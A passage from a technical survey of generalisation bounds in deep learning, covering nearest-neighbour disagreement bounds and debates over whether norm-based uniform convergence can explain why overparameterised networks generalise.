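- how often a nearest-neighbour classifier, working on the network's last hidden layer, mislabels the held-out images;
- how often this classifier and the network disagree;
- how often the network disagrees with the final one, trained on all five parts, on further images without labels.

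For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR10 these shares were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%. Allowances for sampling error bring the total to 12.4%. The table gives this and other results in percent.

| Data and network | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ResNet-18 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| CIFAR10, ResNet-50 | 4.3 | 12.4 |
| CIFAR10, small vision transformer | 12.3 | 31.9 |
| CIFAR10, fully connected | 44.6 | 95.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 19.4 | 44.6 |
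| CIFAR-100, small vision transformer | 37.1 | 99.3 |

The bound is useful only where images of the same class end up close together in the last hidden layer. Göring and colleagues bounded the ImageNet error of a nearest-neighbour classifier at 23.1%, against an error of 20.9%, but the classifier used features from DINOv2, a large image model pretrained on other data. With features from a randomly initialised ResNet-18 instead, the bound was 99.4%.

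In a ten-class problem with random labels, about 90% of the held-out images would be mislabelled, so the bound would be vacuous. The team produced a similar failure with real labels by adding a penalty that pushed images of the same class apart in the hidden layers. On the house-number dataset SVHN, fully connected networks still fitted the training set almost perfectly, but their test accuracy fell towards chance as the nearest-neighbour classifier got worse.

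Splitting the bound into parts also helps to show where double descent comes from. Göring's team widened a ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 with up to 20% of the labels corrupted. As the network grew wider, the error of the nearest-neighbour classifier fell steadily, and only the disagreement between this classifier and the network peaked near the interpolation threshold.

However, the method gives a weaker guarantee than an ordinary test set. The ResNet-50 in the table has an error of 4.3% on CIFAR10's 10,000 test images, so by Hoeffding's inequality its true error is at most 5.5% with 95% confidence.

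## Whether norm-based bounds can explain generalisation

A better proof can tighten a bound that is loose because its original proof was wasteful, but several researchers have argued that norm-based bounds have a deeper fault that no proof can fix.

A norm-based explanation of a network's success has two premises. The first is that training finds a network whose norm is small relative to its margin. The second is that, with high probability over the training sample, every network with a norm that small has a training error close to its test error. Together they imply that the trained network predicts new cases about as well as old ones. Most objections in principle are to the second premise, which is a uniform convergence claim.

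### Noisy labels

If a share q of the labels is unpredictable, no classifier can have a test error below q. A network that fits all its training labels therefore has a gap of at least q between its training and test error, however many examples it is trained on. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that bounds on this gap are vacuous for such networks.

The argument does require r/γ to grow at least as fast as √n, as with random labels. In the numerical example with three hidden layers, the bound implies that a network that fits labels of which 10% are unpredictable needs an r/γ of at least 2.4 for 50,000 images and 24 for five million.

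But a bound that cannot fall below q can still be informative. The best ResNet-50 on CIFAR10 has a test error of about 4%, so at most about 4% of those labels are unpredictable. A bound on the gap could therefore be as low as 4 points on this dataset, where random guessing has an error of 90%. The noise argument rules out bounds that shrink to zero, but it seriously limits bounds only when the labels are very noisy.

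A norm-based bound can reach the noise level exactly. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves uniform convergence for linear regression with Gaussian inputs, but only over the predictors in a class that fit the training data perfectly. This restriction makes the bound much tighter. For weight vectors of norm at most M, the bound on squared test error is roughly M² times the average squared norm of an input, divided by the number of training examples.

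Suppose there are 1,000 examples, the inputs vary in a million directions with variance 0.00001 each, and the labels are pure noise with variance 1. The squared norm of a typical input is 10, and the smallest weights that fit the labels have a squared norm of about 100. The norm-based bound on test error is therefore about 100 × 10/1,000 = 1, which is the noise level, and the actual test error is 1.001. Koehler and colleagues say that norm-based bounds can explain benign overfitting "at least in some settings". Their proof covers linear regression, not deep networks.

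### Bounds that grow with the training set

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found a problem that occurs without label noise. They trained fully connected networks of depth 5 on MNIST training sets of different sizes, using stochastic gradient descent with batch size 1. They stopped training once 99% of the examples had a margin of at least 10. The table shows the effect of using four times as much data, calculated from their fitted growth rates.

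| Quantity | Growth with n | Effect of four times as much data |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | n^(−0.43) | falls by 45% |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | at least n^0.4 | 1.7 times larger |
| Product of spectral norms | n | 4 times larger |
| Two bounds based on spectral norms | at least n^0.68 | 2.6 times larger |

As the training set grew, the networks improved but the bounds got worse. Classical bounds based on the number of weights are also enormous, but they shrink as 1/√n, where n is the size of the training set. Choosing a larger margin threshold did not help. Centring the slices on some other point would not help either, because two networks trained from the same initialisation on different samples also ended up further apart as the samples grew.

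The growth was weaker with larger batches, so it depends on how the network is trained. The main experiment also did not measure path norm. In tests by Zhang and Louis, how path norm changed with more data depended on the optimiser.

### A classifier that defeats uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether a better choice of function class could make the bounds non-vacuous. The smallest class one could use contains only the functions that training returns on typical samples. They constructed a learning problem in which even this class gives a vacuous bound, although every function in it has a very small test error.

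Each input has a signal part and a noise part. In a version with n = 1,000 examples, the signal is a single coordinate equal to 0.063 times the label (+1 or −1). The noise is a million Gaussian coordinates, each with variance 0.000032 and unrelated to the label. The learner is a linear classifier that starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step, which sums the training inputs, each multiplied by its label.

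The signal weight ends at 63, so the signal contributes 63 × 0.063 = 4 to the margin of every input. The noise weights are the sum of the 1,000 training inputs' noise vectors, each multiplied by its input's label. A new input's noise is almost perpendicular to that sum, so it changes the margin by about 1 either way. A training input's noise is part of the sum, so it adds 32 to that input's margin.

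| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 4 | 0 ± 1 | about 4 |
| Training input | 4 | 32 ± 1 | about 36 |
| Training input with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 ± 1 | about −28 |

The classifier labels every training example correctly and misclassifies about one new input in 25,000. But reversing the signs of the noise coordinates makes it misclassify every training input.

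This breaks uniform convergence because Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed sample is exactly as likely as the original. Suppose the guarantee may fail on 5% of samples. At most another 5% have a reversed twin on which it fails, so for at least 90% of samples it must hold on both the sample and its twin. Training on one of these samples returns a classifier in the class with a test error of 0.004% but an error of 100% on the twin. The bound must therefore be at least 99.99 points.

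The usual norm-based bound fails here in the way the MNIST experiments suggest. The Euclidean norm of the weights is 6√n, so the √n in the bound cancels and the complexity term is about 190 points for every n. With the ℓ1 norm, which is the path norm of a linear predictor, the term is several thousand points.

Neural networks can behave in the same way. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to distinguish points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label. This new set has the same distribution as the training set, yet the network misclassified all of it. They conjecture that gradient descent generally learns a simple boundary with tiny distortions around the training points, which hardly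 affect test error but make uniform convergence fail.

Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge a gap in their argument. On the reversed sample, the classifier looks much worse than it is, so the argument doesn't rule out a bound that only limits how much *better* a classifier can look than it is. Such a bound would hold easily in this example, since every classifier in the class has a tiny test error. But standard proofs limit both kinds of error. Flipping all the random signs leaves Rademacher complexity unchanged, so it has to be large if classifiers in the class can look either much better or much worse than they are. Path-norm bounds inherit this problem. Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds do too, and know of no easy way to make any of these tools one-sided. Their result also leaves open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as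 weight decay.

*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) reports the finding as showing that uniform convergence is insufficient, and turns to other tools. But *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) describes it as a limitation in specific settings, and still controls the norm to analyse networks with far more weights than examples. Yi and colleagues attribute much of the looseness of current norm-based bounds to particular proof steps, such as adding equally strong noise to every weight.

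### Bounding a surrogate

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that uniform convergence need not apply to the trained classifier itself. It can apply to a surrogate, a similar classifier that depends less on the training sample. The gap of the trained classifier is then the sum of three terms:

- the test error of the trained classifier minus that of the surrogate;
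- the gap of the surrogate;
- the training error of the surrogate minus that of the trained classifier.

Only the surrogate's generalisation gap needs uniform convergence. In the linear example, the natural surrogate is the same classifier without its noise weights. It has one weight, so uniform convergence is easy to prove for it, and it makes no errors.

Nagarajan and Kolter considered this simplified classifier and objected that a bound for it does not explain why the original generalises. The surrogate argument addresses this objection by comparing the test errors of the two classifiers. But in this example, the comparison requires knowing that the noise is Gaussian and unrelated to the label. Nobody knows the distribution of real images in this way, so *Bound to Disagree* instead measures how often two models disagree.

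Negrea and her co-authors worked through a similar example in full. In one version, each input is a random string of 41 bits, and the label is the more common bit. The learner knows the correct rule but gets an input wrong if its exact opposite, with every bit flipped, was in the training set. With 1,000 training strings, it makes no training errors, and its test error is below one in a billion. But it is nearly always wrong on the sample of opposite strings, so uniform convergence fails as before.

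The surrogate discards the first k bits of every training string and redraws them at random for each prediction. This leaves the average test error unchanged. An opposite string now causes an error only if the redrawn bits match the discarded ones, which has probability 1/2ᵏ. By their formula, the bound on the learner's gap is about 900 points for k = 10, 26 points for k = 15 and 0.7 points for k = 20.

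The same method handles label noise in linear regression. The surrogate is the smallest-norm fit to the training data with the noise removed from the labels. It misses each noisy label by the amount of noise, so the difference in training error between it and the fit to the noisy labels accounts for the noise level. Uniform convergence only has to bound the remainder, which shrinks to zero under Bartlett, Long and colleagues' conditions for benign overfitting.

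A surrogate can also make the argument empty. If it does not depend on the sample at all, uniform convergence holds trivially and the three terms together just restate the gap. If it keeps all the information about the sample, it is the trained classifier again. Negrea and colleagues warn about both extremes. Their method therefore splits the explanation into a part that uniform convergence provides and a part that must come from elsewhere.

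### Bounds that ignore the algorithm or the data distribution

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every learning algorithm and data distribution. They prove that no bound computed only from the training sample and the learned function can be uniformly tight when the model class is large compared with the sample.

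Suppose a stall has 1,000 mangoes, each labelled good or bad by a coin toss. A shopper has tasted 500 of them and has a rule that gets all 500 right. The shopper may have got the rule from a friend who knows every label, in which case its test error over all 1,000 mangoes is 0%. Or the shopper may have tossed coins for the 500 untasted mangoes, in which case the rule is wrong on about 250 of the 1,000, a test error of about 25%.

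The rule and the sample are the same in both cases, so any formula that uses only these two gives the same answer and is off by at least 12.5 points in one of them. The theorem extends this to every class whose VC dimension is at least twice the number of training examples, where any such formula is off by about 12.5 points or more for roughly half of the combinations of algorithm and distribution in the construction.

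Gastpar and his co-authors think the theorem covers path norm, among other measures. A path-norm bound has to be true for the coin-tossing shopper, so it must allow a gap of at least 25 points there, and it then allows the same gap for the friend's perfect rule. They think this partly explains the failures that Jiang and colleagues observed in thousands of trained networks.

A defender of norm-based bounds can answer that the bound is loose only in a case of no practical interest. The labels in this example follow no pattern, so any network that reproduces them has a large norm, and the bound is too pessimistic only about a rule supplied by someone who already knew the labels. If real tasks have simple patterns, a bound can be loose on such examples and tight on photographs. Gastpar and colleagues accept that uniform tightness may not matter to everyone, and that a bound's tightness can be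 checked on a particular network. But they want anyone who proposes a bound for such large classes to state the distributions or algorithms for which it should be tight.

Knowing the algorithm solves only part of the problem. A parity function indicates whether a hidden subset of a string's bits contains an odd number of ones. Any two different parity functions disagree on half of all strings. With 39 examples of 40-bit strings, at least two parity functions fit every label, and the learner must choose one. Its test error is 0% if it chooses correctly and 50% otherwise. Even someone with the sample and the learner's complete code can't tell which, so any estimate of its test error is off by at least 25 percentage points in one of the two cases.

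Gastpar's team generalised this into a trade-off. If an algorithm learns part of a sufficiently rich class well, no bound for that algorithm can be tight on every distribution. For a version with 11 labels, they showed that no estimate can be within 45 percentage points of the true error more than about 60% of the time, while a coin toss achieves 50%. Parity functions are very different from image recognition, but networks can represent them and, with some architectures, provably learn some of them.

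*Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for linear regression. Commonly proved types of bounds must sometimes be very loose for the smallest-norm predictor that fits the data, so a useful complexity measure has to depend on the data distribution.

Some researchers have therefore turned to other methods. Nagarajan's 2021 thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, estimates test error from unlabelled data, which carry information about the distribution. Chatterjee and Zielinski accept the case against uniform convergence and rely on stability instead. They argue that training is stable when the gradients of different examples point in similar directions, as in their small problem where examples share a feature. Because the directions of the gradients depend on the data, stability cannot be guaranteed for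 all datasets.

### Simple classes and simple networks

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems give tighter bounds for simple classes, not simple functions. This objection depends on the two being different. A class of two very complicated functions has as little capacity as a class of two straight lines. Conversely, each function sin(αx) is described by a single number α, but the class of all such functions has infinite VC dimension.

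A single function's simplicity also depends on the language used to describe it. Sterkenburg and his co-authors think that calling a network's low norm, smoothness or short description "simplicity" makes an assumption about the data look like an established principle.

The path-norm bound looks like a counterexample because it gives a network a better guarantee when its r/γ is lower. Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that the norm only defines a class of networks.

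Sterkenburg and his co-authors are right about this, and the freedom to centre the slices anywhere, which Ebtekar and colleagues described for linear predictors, supports this answer. If we choose a complicated network g before seeing the data and measure the path norm of what has to be added to it, the same theorem gives networks close to g the good guarantee, even though they are all complicated.

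Norm-based bounds could still explain something about generalisation. If a trained network had an r/γ of 2, the theorem would limit its generalisation gap to about 10 points in the earlier example with 50,000 images, without assuming that the world is simple. We would still have to explain why a network with such a small norm fits the data, just as the classical theory leaves open why a chosen class contains a good function. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) adds that nobody can yet calculate the norms of trained weights in advance, so a norm-based bound can't predict how well training will go.

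The objection is much stronger against the claim that networks generalise because training picks the *smallest* norm among all the networks that fit the training data. Gradient descent on a linear predictor also finds the smallest-norm fit to random labels, and that fit predicts no better than chance on new data. Only the absolute size of the norm separates this case from training on true labels, and for practical networks the bounds that use it are usually vacuous.

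### Soft preferences

Andrew Gordon Wilson defends a broader version of the idea in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. Wilson argues that a model class can be arbitrarily large if the learning method softly prefers some functions over others. One example is a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty that gets stronger for higher powers. It uses mainly the low powers on data with a simple pattern, and uses the high powers to fit every point on pure noise. So a model that isn't a neural network can also fit random labels and still generalise on real ones.

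Wilson contrasts soft preferences with Rademacher complexity and VC dimension, which penalise a class for its size. Norm-based bounds fall between the two. They use Rademacher complexity inside each slice, but the union over slices favours small norms, much as the weights P(f) favour some functions in the bound for countable classes. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that Wilson's main theorem is a form of structural risk minimisation, the classical method of dividing a large class into slices and balancing fit against complexity. Wilson agrees that structural risk minimisation is one kind of soft preference, but says that people have usually used it to justify models of moderate size.

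The bound depends heavily on the choice of preference. Wilson prefers functions with short descriptions, and cites a 2022 bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR10 error of a network with millions of weights. Göring and colleagues list 58.2% for the 2022 compression method on the same dataset, so the lower figure probably comes from a version that uses some of the training data to set the preference. Both bounds are informative, unlike the path-norm bound for ResNets.

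Wilson also doubts that the optimiser's bias towards certain solutions matters much. Wilson cites an experiment in which researchers drew random weights until they found networks with a low training loss. These networks generalised about as well as ones trained by stochastic gradient descent. Wilson explains this by saying that, in large networks, weights that fit the data and generalise well take up far more of the weight space than weights that fit the data but generalise badly. If so, a small norm need not come from gradient descent, and results about which norm an optimiser tends to keep small would explain less than they seem to.

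A soft preference still has to suit the data, and *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) makes the same point about bounds with unequal weights. Wilson argues that a preference for short descriptions suits real data because large networks and real-world datasets both favour them. Sterkenburg and his co-authors treat this fit as an assumption. They find it hard to believe a general claim that the world is simple, and suggest studying how people collect and organise datasets, or studying one domain at a time. For photographs, they cite Batterman and Woodward, who trace the success of deep networks to particular statistical regularities in natural images.
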